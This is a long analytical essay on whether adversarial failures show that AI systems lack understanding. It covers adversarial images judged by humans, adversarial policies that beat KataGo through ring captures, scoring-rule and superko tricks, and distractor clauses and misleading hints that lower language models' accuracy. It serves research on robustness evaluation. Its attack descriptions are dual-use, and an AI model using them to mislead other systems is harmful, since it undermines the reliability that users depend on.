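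If people would have labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46 per cent, which implies that they got about 64 per cent of the difficult pictures right. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 44 per cent. The human figure for the whole set is probably a little high, because it assumes perfect scores on pictures that people weren't tested on. The measured drop in accuracy from clean to altered pictures may also be too large, because participants saw the clean versions second and could have remembered the altered ones.

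People misidentified about 36 per cent of the altered images. The attack may have fooled them, in which case they share some of the network's failures. Or it may have damaged the images so badly that the original label was no longer right, in which case the network's answer wasn't a failure either. The researchers distinguish between "valid and invalid adversarial images". On both readings, these images are little evidence against the network. The 64 per cent that people could still recognise do show a difference between people and one of the most robust networks of its time.

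The difficulty is clearest with pictures on the border between two categories, which *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses to bring out differences in how people perceive them. When people disagree about what a picture shows, a network has no clear right answer to miss.

### The sizes side by side

The experiments are easier to compare when every change is on a scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each value by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.077$ of its range, or about 20 levels. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the panda's pixels changed by less than one level.

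| Picture | Who classified it | Change to each pixel value, out of 255 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | The network that the search used | Less than 1 | Label becomes "gibbon" |
| Two versions of one photograph | A network that the search did not use | At most 2 | Picks the intended version 85.3% of the time |
| Two versions of one photograph | People with unlimited time | At most 2 | Pick the intended version 52% of the time |
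| Cat, spider, cabbage and so on | People, after 63 milliseconds | At most 32 | Accuracy falls by less than 10% |
| Animal altered using an ordinary network | People, after 200 milliseconds | About 20 | Almost none |
| Animal altered using an adversarially trained network | People, after 200 milliseconds | About 20 | About 90% of answers change |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and because a limit on total size lets some pixels change by far more than 20 levels if others change by less. Still, the changes that reliably altered people's answers were more than 20 times as large as the change to the panda.

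The gap is much smaller for adversarially trained networks. Gaziv and colleagues found that changing the same number of answers typically took about twice as much perturbation for people as for such a network. The smaller gap does not show that these networks see roughly as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a network could be about as hard to fool as a person and still sort pictures differently.

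### Searching a stand-in for the brain

Nobody can read the connections in a person's brain the way a program that searches for adversarial examples reads a network's weights. A researcher could try to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and asking the person about each change. For a picture with 150,528 pixel values, this would take about 84 hours at two seconds a question, and it would give the direction for only one step. Gaziv and colleagues used between 200 and 2,000 steps for each picture. In any case, changing a single pixel wouldn't change anyone's answer. More efficient methods need fewer questions, but still far too many for a volunteer.

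Researchers therefore search a network and hope that the result transfers to people. If it doesn't, the people may be robust, or the network may be a poor stand-in for them. The choice of network matters a great deal. If Gaziv and colleagues had tested only perturbations from ordinary networks, they would have concluded, very wrongly, that people are almost immune to changes of size 30. Searching a better stand-in might turn up smaller changes that fool people, so all the human failure rates in these experiments are lower bounds on what a direct search could achieve.

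*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes to test network models of those areas, to try to improve the models as stand-ins for the brain. It focuses on image changes too small for people to notice. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how a real brain responds to noise designed this way.

The comparison is fairer if the search for errors has no access to the tested network's weights, just as it has no access to the workings of a person's brain. Gaziv and colleagues measured the twofold difference this way, by testing perturbations on a second network that had started from different random weights. But the second network had the same design and training as the first, so it was more similar to the first network than a human brain is. Even the twofold difference may therefore overstate how much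 more robust people are.

Step 2 of the parity argument has good support for visible changes and hurried viewers, but it remains unsettled for changes as small as the panda's. That is enough to refute the claim that any failure found by search *proves* a lack of understanding. The panda can still be evidence, because when researchers used changes of 2 levels and a stand-in for both the network and people, the network followed the perturbation far more often than people did.

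### Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should interpret the failures of machines as carefully as they interpret those of babies. Babies drop their toys, but they also stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and merely have poor control of their hands. Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison between humans and machines "species-fair".

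Some perturbations are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so people's failure to see them isn't evidence about how people recognise animals. Researchers can give the machine some of the limits of human vision, as Elsayed and colleagues did by passing its input through a model of the eye. When the perturbation had to work through this model eye, it began to look dog-like to people as well.

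Some experiments limit people to the answers available to the machine. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "coloured stripes" if that isn't on the list. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 strange patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel, and asked them to guess the network's label. Given a choice between that label and a random one, people picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, about nine people in ten matched the network more often than chance.

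Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the network on two pictures was counted as beating chance. Under that scoring, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. On average, participants agreed with the network on about 10 per cent of the pictures, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on half or more.

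Dujmović and colleagues also changed the incorrect answer choices. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People could guess that label from the colour if the other choices were random, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead. They did the same for nine other patterns. People's agreement with the network fell from 49.8 per cent with random alternatives to 28.5 per cent, where chance was 25 per cent. The network had a thousand labels to choose from and was more than 99 per cent confident in its choices. For new static-like patterns that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was no better than chance.

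The reanalysis is convincing. Some of the network's labels make sense to people, but mostly because of a colour or a shape that many objects share. Neither study supports the parity argument much, since people who guess which label a machine gave aren't misclassifying the image themselves. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture.

Firestone also proposes adapting the task to each system. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy seemed to fall gradually, which looked like a basic difference until another team noticed that the patches had been chosen by testing people. When patches were chosen by testing the network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

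A difference that survives such adjustments is more likely to be deep. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial but nine networks could do barely better than chance. Even then, other network designs may not fail. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn against concluding from visual-reasoning tests that a system needs human-like feedback connections to pass them.

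Poor eyesight could reasonably explain why people can't see a change of less than one level, as in the panda image. It explains changes of 2 levels less well, because the 52 per cent result shows that at least a trace of those patterns reaches the brain. People seem to receive the faint signal but give it very little weight when it conflicts with the rest of the picture. The birdwatcher who said "wren" with a robin in full view gave the weaker evidence too much weight.

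### Looking again

A person who doubts her first impression can look longer, move closer or ask where the picture came from. An ordinary classifier processes the picture once and returns one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone add that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, and that a classifier cannot express the difference.

Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons why the altered images don't easily fool people who have more time. The brain has many feedback connections, which their classifiers lacked, and these may make it more robust. Or people with more time may be just as easy to fool, but by perturbations that a search on networks without feedback doesn't find.

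People still did much better than the networks when they saw each image for only 63 milliseconds, which almost ruled out a second look. A defender of the network could ask for such a limit on the grounds that a second look is a resource, like the bookkeeper's pencil and paper. But a second look also lets people correct themselves, as a bookkeeper does when she checks her sum. A viewer who says "that's a dog, but someone has done something to its fur" shows that she can separate the animal from marks on its picture, which the network failed to do with the panda.

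Viewers in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment had less than a second to look at each image and answered by pressing one of nine buttons, so they could not describe what they saw as "a dog with a cat drawn on it". If people had several minutes and could answer in their own words, researchers could find out how many of those viewers had really mistaken the animal and how many had only chosen the closest available answer.

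## The Go program that amateurs can beat

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a Go program can reconsider its first judgement before each move by examining positions that might follow, often thousands of them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human player. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs.

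### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty crossings next to a group are its *liberties*. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board.

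A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe, or *alive*. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group is *dead* if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does. Many fights are races between two surrounded groups that lack two eyes, and the group with fewer liberties usually loses. A player who miscounts liberties can therefore lose a large group that looked safe.

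The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the two parts of such a program to a player's intuition and simulation. KataGo's intuition comes from a neural network, which gives each possible move a probability of being the right one and estimates who will win. The simulation is a search that builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each of KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

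$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate of KataGo's prospects after move $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the network assigns to $c$. $N$ is the number of positions in this part of the tree, $n(c)$ is the number of those that follow $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with good estimates so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly examined.

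The search can correct the network but also depends on it. If the search has examined two moves equally often, and the network rates one at 0.1 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, the second term for the first move is a five-hundredth of that for the other. The network also estimates who is winning at the end of each line. If it wrongly evaluates a group as safe, the estimate won't change until the search reaches positions where the danger is obvious.

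KataGo learned by playing against itself, which is called *self-play*. Training adjusted its network to match the moves its search preferred and to predict who won. Nearly all its training data therefore came from positions that KataGo itself tends to reach.

### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues trained their program, the *adversary*, in much the same way, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position but could not read the weights, so it had less access than the search that altered the panda image.

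The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version. Whenever it won often enough, they switched it to a later version or let KataGo search further.

The researchers who trained the adversary wanted a circular result, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and human players beat the adversary. If the adversary were simply a better Go player, its wins would not point to any particular flaw in KataGo.

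### A win that depends on the scoring rules

Training the first adversary took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search.

It did this by taking one corner and letting KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It then put a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too, which ended the game.

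Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. The computer rules for these games remove only stones whose capture is certain, and neither player scores an empty area that touches both colours. The scattered stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary kept its corner and won.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under these rules, that its network receives the rules as part of its input, and that they had switched off the optional features for playing by human conventions. KataGo did make a losing mistake under those rules, but the mistake was about when to stop playing and how a computer counts the board. This isn't evidence that KataGo confuses living groups with dead ones, because people would also have treated the scattered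 stones as dead.

Wang and colleagues easily repaired the flaw by barring KataGo from passing while further play could still change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and they trained a second one against the repaired program.

### Capturing a ring

Training the second adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a large ring of connected stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it by filling its liberties. This method does not depend on the scoring rules. For most of the game KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99 per cent, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

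| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions a move. Examining ten million takes more than an hour a move on an expensive home computer. The adversary examined only 600 positions a move.

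Yet the adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The match was slightly unfair to the adversary because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that the team did not run. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions a move. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

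The adversary found this weakness only after a great deal of computing, and KataGo's many users had apparently missed it since 2019. But the search produced an idea that a person can learn and that works game after game, against several programs. A single sequence of moves that won one game would have been weak evidence, like a single error among 460 variations of a question. The length of the search doesn't explain why the same mistake happens every time.

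### Going round in circles

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the weakness comes from how its network counts liberties. The network is *convolutional*, which means that each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, it has to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches and comes to an end, but in a ring the totals can keep going round, and the network may count the same liberties again each time.

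Suppose a ring has 6 liberties and a group racing against it has 10, so the ring should lose. If the count goes around three times, the ring appears to have 18 liberties and to be winning easily.

A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which would use more of the network's capacity. Wu guesses that large rings in danger occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand. If he is right, training did little to reward the correct method, and the network has learned a substitute for counting liberties that nearly always gives the right answer, as the bookkeeper's faulty addition does for small sums.

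The best support comes from changing the positions. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement often disappears when someone breaks the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a ring. The activity was fairly similar up to the twenty-fifth layer and clearly different in a few parts of the next layer.

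*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post that explains the attack, doubts that miscounting fully explains the error, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replies persuasively that if KataGo solves those problems without a large ring and fails with one, the ring must be what matters. His argument shows what triggers the error, but not that the network literally counts in laps. Wu gave his account only about a 70 per cent chance of being broadly right.

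### Three defences

If the network fails because its training included too few rings, training it on more of them should help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this remedy and two others. In each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

As a first remedy, from December 2022 Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from prepared positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. Tseng and colleagues tried a second remedy, nine rounds of adversarial training in which they alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. For the third, they built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can pass information directly between distant points.

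| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, network of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
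| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks took much less computing than training the programs they beat. The gift attack used 6 per cent as much as its victim's training. After the nine rounds, the ninth adversary had used 26 per cent as much as the program it faced, and the separately trained adversary had used less than 5 per cent.

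The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions. Learning to resist the attacks in the nine rounds also took only one-eighteenth of the computing used to find them. But resistance to one kind of ring carried over poorly to the next. The rings differed mainly in size and in the shape of the group inside, and Tseng and colleagues found that people cope with all of them about equally well.

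The transformer's failure counts against the most specific part of Wu's theory, which blames convolution. If convolution were the whole cause, a network without it should have been safe, but even the original adversary, which was not trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only opponents with the same weaknesses may never have its mistakes about rings exposed. This fits the other part of Wu's theory, that rings were too rare in training. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

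The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't measure the versions people used in 2025 and 2026. KataGo's developer has added positions from earlier attacks to its training, which probably makes those attacks less effective. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks also had this kind of training, but both lost to newly trained adversaries. Showing that a later network is safe would require testing it against another newly trained adversary.

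### The gift

The "gift" attack works without a ring. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones next to an adversary group that is as good as dead. The adversary captures them. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier whole-board position, which the *superko* rule forbids. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, which saves the group.

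KataGo's network had trained with the superko rule, and its input even marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in such positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. The change mattered to the task, so the network clearly fails the first half of Harding and Sharadin's test. Wu's explanation is that the rule almost never affects the right move, and that the same shape is usually harmless when the stones are played in a different order.

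### The dispute about "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it. The post was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, but its writer changed the title after readers objected that a game is "solved" only when someone has worked out perfect play, which nobody has done for Go.

Some readers also resisted the new claim because the strategy people used to beat KataGo had been found by a machine, using a lot of computation. They thought the adversary deserved part of the credit. But chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get full credit for their wins. Pelrine had no computer helping him during the games. He had to learn a general plan and adapt it to each position, as a player would with a good idea from any teacher.

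The wins therefore belong to Pelrine, but they don't make him a stronger player than KataGo in the usual sense. Ratings such as Elo, which chess and Go players use, assign each player a single number and predict that a player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent will win with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A single Elo rating for each player cannot describe these results, because they are circular. The adversary's win rate of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would put it far above KataGo. KataGo is itself far above every professional, so a novice who beat the adversary should be the best player in the world.

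Calling a program "superhuman" is a similar attempt to put everyone on one scale. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who led the project, said his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". These descriptions are better than either extreme because KataGo beats people who play ordinary Go but can lose to people who know about rings.

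Professionals might have similar weaknesses, but nobody can look for them by making a professional play thousands of games and forget each one. KataGo's weights do not change between games, so an adversary can practise against the same opponent indefinitely, and a trick that works once keeps working. A person who lost a large ring would watch out for the next one. Not learning between games makes KataGo's weaknesses easier to find than a person's, but it is also a real difference in ability, because learning from a loss is part of being good at Go.

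### Does KataGo know what a living group is?

There is a good case that KataGo understands what a living group is and misjudges only one rare shape, a group that forms a ring. It judges ordinary groups better than any professional does, and it could hardly win otherwise. Breaking the ring often corrects its judgment. We would still say that a bookkeeper who missed one carry can add, and by the same standard KataGo can tell living groups from dead ones.

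The defences make this view harder to maintain. Suppose a colleague teaches the bookkeeper to carry into the millions, and she then forgets to carry into the tens of millions. He corrects that, and she forgets the next column. At some point he should conclude that she has memorised some columns and never learned what carrying is. KataGo's training on rings followed much the same pattern. The definition of a liberty does not depend on a group's shape, so a person who understands it can apply it to a ring of any size.

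Wu partly excuses the program on the grounds that fights around rings vary enormously, depending on eyes, liberties and what else is at stake, and that professionals find some comparable fights hard even after a lifetime of study. But according to Tseng and colleagues, people find the rings in the winning attacks easy, which weakens this excuse.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes. That goes a little beyond their evidence, which consists of lost games. The difference Wang and colleagues found in the network's later layers shows that part of it responds to rings, although this response may be the faulty count itself. A safer conclusion is that the network has no general method for judging rings, and so probably lacks the human concept of a liberty, even though its substitute is good enough to beat professionals.

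Besides its neural network, KataGo contains ordinary code that applies the rules of capture exactly, and its search uses that code. When the search follows a line of play as far as the capture, the program gets the result right, whatever the network predicted. With unlimited search it would play perfectly. Giving it more search is therefore a fair test of whether removing a limit restores success, and the results differ between the two attacks.

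The gift is only two or three moves deep, so a modest search can often find the refutation. The attack becomes much less effective as KataGo examines more positions. Pelrine made it work when KataGo examined one position per move, but several human attempts failed at 256 and 512. Judged on its own, the network has missed a rule of Go, but the whole program mostly withstands the attack at its usual strength.

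KataGo also loses to ring attacks when it searches before each move. Searching ten million positions a move reduced the original adversary's win rate only to 72 per cent, and Pelrine later used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions a move, after only two failed attempts. Limited search is a poor excuse for these losses, because a beginner can learn to see the danger, while KataGo still loses most of its games with more than an hour's calculation for each move.

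Even if a longer search saved the ring, that would not show that KataGo understood why the ring was weak. A beginner who tries every move until one works may be just as lost in the next position. Human players also read ahead, and this doesn't count against their understanding, but they usually know which group is in danger before they start.

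## Language models and reworded problems

Finding the ring attack on KataGo took thousands of GPU-days, but many of the inputs that mislead language models are ordinary sentences that a researcher can write in a minute. The researcher picks one change that should distinguish a system that understands from one that relies on a shortcut.

Psychologists studied a similar case long before language models existed. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic at shows in Germany, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his trainer, who unknowingly gave away the answers through his body language. Hans usually got the answer wrong when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer.

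Hans's many correct answers did not show whether he could add, because a horse that read posture would have given them too. Pfungst's test helped because he removed the cue without changing the arithmetic. Hans did have a real skill, but it was reading movements that people had missed rather than doing arithmetic.

### Matching words instead of reading

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They added a sentence that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. Suppose a paragraph says that workers finished the Alton crossing in 1932, and the question is "In what year did the bridge at Alton open?" The added sentence might be "The bridge at Belford opened in the year 1951." A program that looks for the sentence most like the question will answer 1951.

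"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (Jia and Liang, 2017) scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. Adding distracting sentences to the passages lowered the average score of sixteen published models from 75 to 36 per cent. When ungrammatical strings of words were also allowed, the average for four models fell to 7 per cent.

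Jia and Liang also gave the passages with added sentences to people, and took the majority answer of three for each question. The human score fell by 13.1 points, but much of that fall came from scoring each question by the worst result from up to five versions. If a group of three makes an unrelated slip on 3 per cent of questions, at least one of five groups will slip on about 14 per cent of them ($1 - 0.97^5$). With one added sentence per question, the human score fell by only 3.4 points. The models' fall of 39 points is also a worst-case figure, but a few careless slips can't explain it.

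McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A program can do well on the usual tests by answering "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. So they generated pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The leading models of the time got most of the pairs wrong when the second sentence did not follow. Naik and colleagues had earlier tested the same shortcut by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer.

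Premise 2, that anyone who understood the task would get this input right, is very plausible for the judge and the lawyer. The sentences also help us distinguish between two explanations of the models' earlier success, as the perfect forgery did for Kevin, so the mistakes are good evidence that those models succeeded for the wrong reasons. The models are now long out of date.

### Oliver's kiwis

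In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to arithmetic. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems with the same reasoning steps as the originals. They then made harder versions with extra steps, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized, and the question is how many kiwis he has in all.

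A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the answer is

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190$$

Two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185. This is the mistake one would expect from a program that has learned to turn each number in a problem into an operation.

The team tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of them.

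| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One clause that doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. They add that even changing the names in a problem made scores vary more than one would expect from a pupil who understood the mathematics. They did not test any pupils, so this comparison rests on a guess about how pupils would score.

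### How much of the drop is chance?

In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors argue that most of the variation needs no special explanation. If a model gets each problem right with probability $p$, and each problem is independent, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With $p$ about 0.79, Gemma2-9B's scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points if its answers were independent. Their actual standard deviation on the 50 sets was smaller, at 3.0 points, probably because every set came from the same templates.

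The drop in scores from the original problems to the new ones is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores, but it comes from only 100 problems. A model that scored 87 on them might easily have scored 83 on another 100 of the same difficulty. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant on those assumptions, but they doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

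Most of the models scored lower on the new problems. A hundred problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of three or four points, so a non-significant result does not show that there was no drop. When Ivanova and colleagues analyzed seven models from separate families together, they found weak evidence of a real drop.

Part of the fall in accuracy may come from larger numbers. One original problem involved 62 toys, while its template draws the total from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers like the original's, and 82.1 per cent with the template's. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9, but it comes from a single template, and the gap for Llama3-8B was under one point. They also found that Llama3-8B made more mistakes in sums with more carries.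 Like the bookkeeper's dropped carry, such mistakes don't show that the question was misread.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again, accounting for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a significant change. The new problems had larger numbers on the whole than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

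The causes also seem to differ between models. Phi-2 showed the effect when it wrote its solution in words but not when it wrote a program for a computer to run, which suggests that its arithmetic is weak. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. These diagnoses are tentative because an effect can also stop being statistically significant when the sample is too small to show it.

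None of this explains the results on problems with irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on those problems, and a fall from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent is far too large to be explained by chance or a few long sums.

### Is the clause irrelevant?

A defender of the models can say that the kiwi question is a trick. Teachers rarely include a detail in a problem for no reason, so a pupil may reasonably suspect that the five small kiwis should be left out of the total.

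*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this defence. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 of the changed-number problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and kept only 117. For example, it kept a clause saying that some of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, in a problem that asked for the number of children of some kind. It rejected one saying that a basketball player's three-point shots had later been counted as two-pointers, because that might well change his total.

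The test covered GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered problems, scores dropped almost as much as in the original paper. On the 117 problems left after filtering, the models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, indistinguishable from no loss. The post concludes that the models had reasonably judged what the questioner meant.

This is probably right for many of the clauses. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model, and if a clause leads one language model into an unnecessary calculation, another may also judge it relevant. The filter could then have removed the problems that expose a shared fault. The judgements also varied between models, with a second model keeping 36 per cent of the clauses and GPT-5.5 keeping 12 per cent. With only 117 problems, the standard deviation of the score is about 2 points for a model that gets 95 per cent right, so the result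 rules out a drop of 30 points but not one of 4.

Giving the problems to people could settle the matter. If most adults answer 190 to the kiwi problem, the models' 185 is a mistake by an independent standard. If many adults also subtract the small ones, the problem is a bad test of anyone's understanding. People would presumably disagree about the basketball clause, but not about another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, which lists the current prices of Liam's school supplies, mentions that everything was 10 per cent cheaper last year, and asks what he should pay now. The answer is \$291. OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered \$261.90, even though last year's prices don't affect what Liam pays now.

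Misleading text can also be false instead of irrelevant. *Seirênes* (2026) trains one model to write hints that lead another model to wrong answers in mathematics. Appending these hints to problems also lowered the accuracy of two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The hints tend to begin with a correct step and then add a bad one, such as an invalid cancellation. A hint might divide both sides of $x^2 = 3x$ by $x$, which loses the solution $x = 0$.

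These failures are weaker evidence against understanding than the answer to Liam's problem. The hints come from a program trained to mislead, and a student who trusts her teacher might well accept a false step that looks familiar. But a student who understands algebra should find the mistake if asked to check the step. Comparing how often models and students find such mistakes when asked to check would be more informative than the fall in accuracy alone.

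### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* opens with an error that GPT-4o made without being given any misleading text. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why exams work for people. An exam contains only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

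To make this exact, they let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* $f$ labels each piece valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

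Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them all correctly but still interprets the concept differently from $f^*$.

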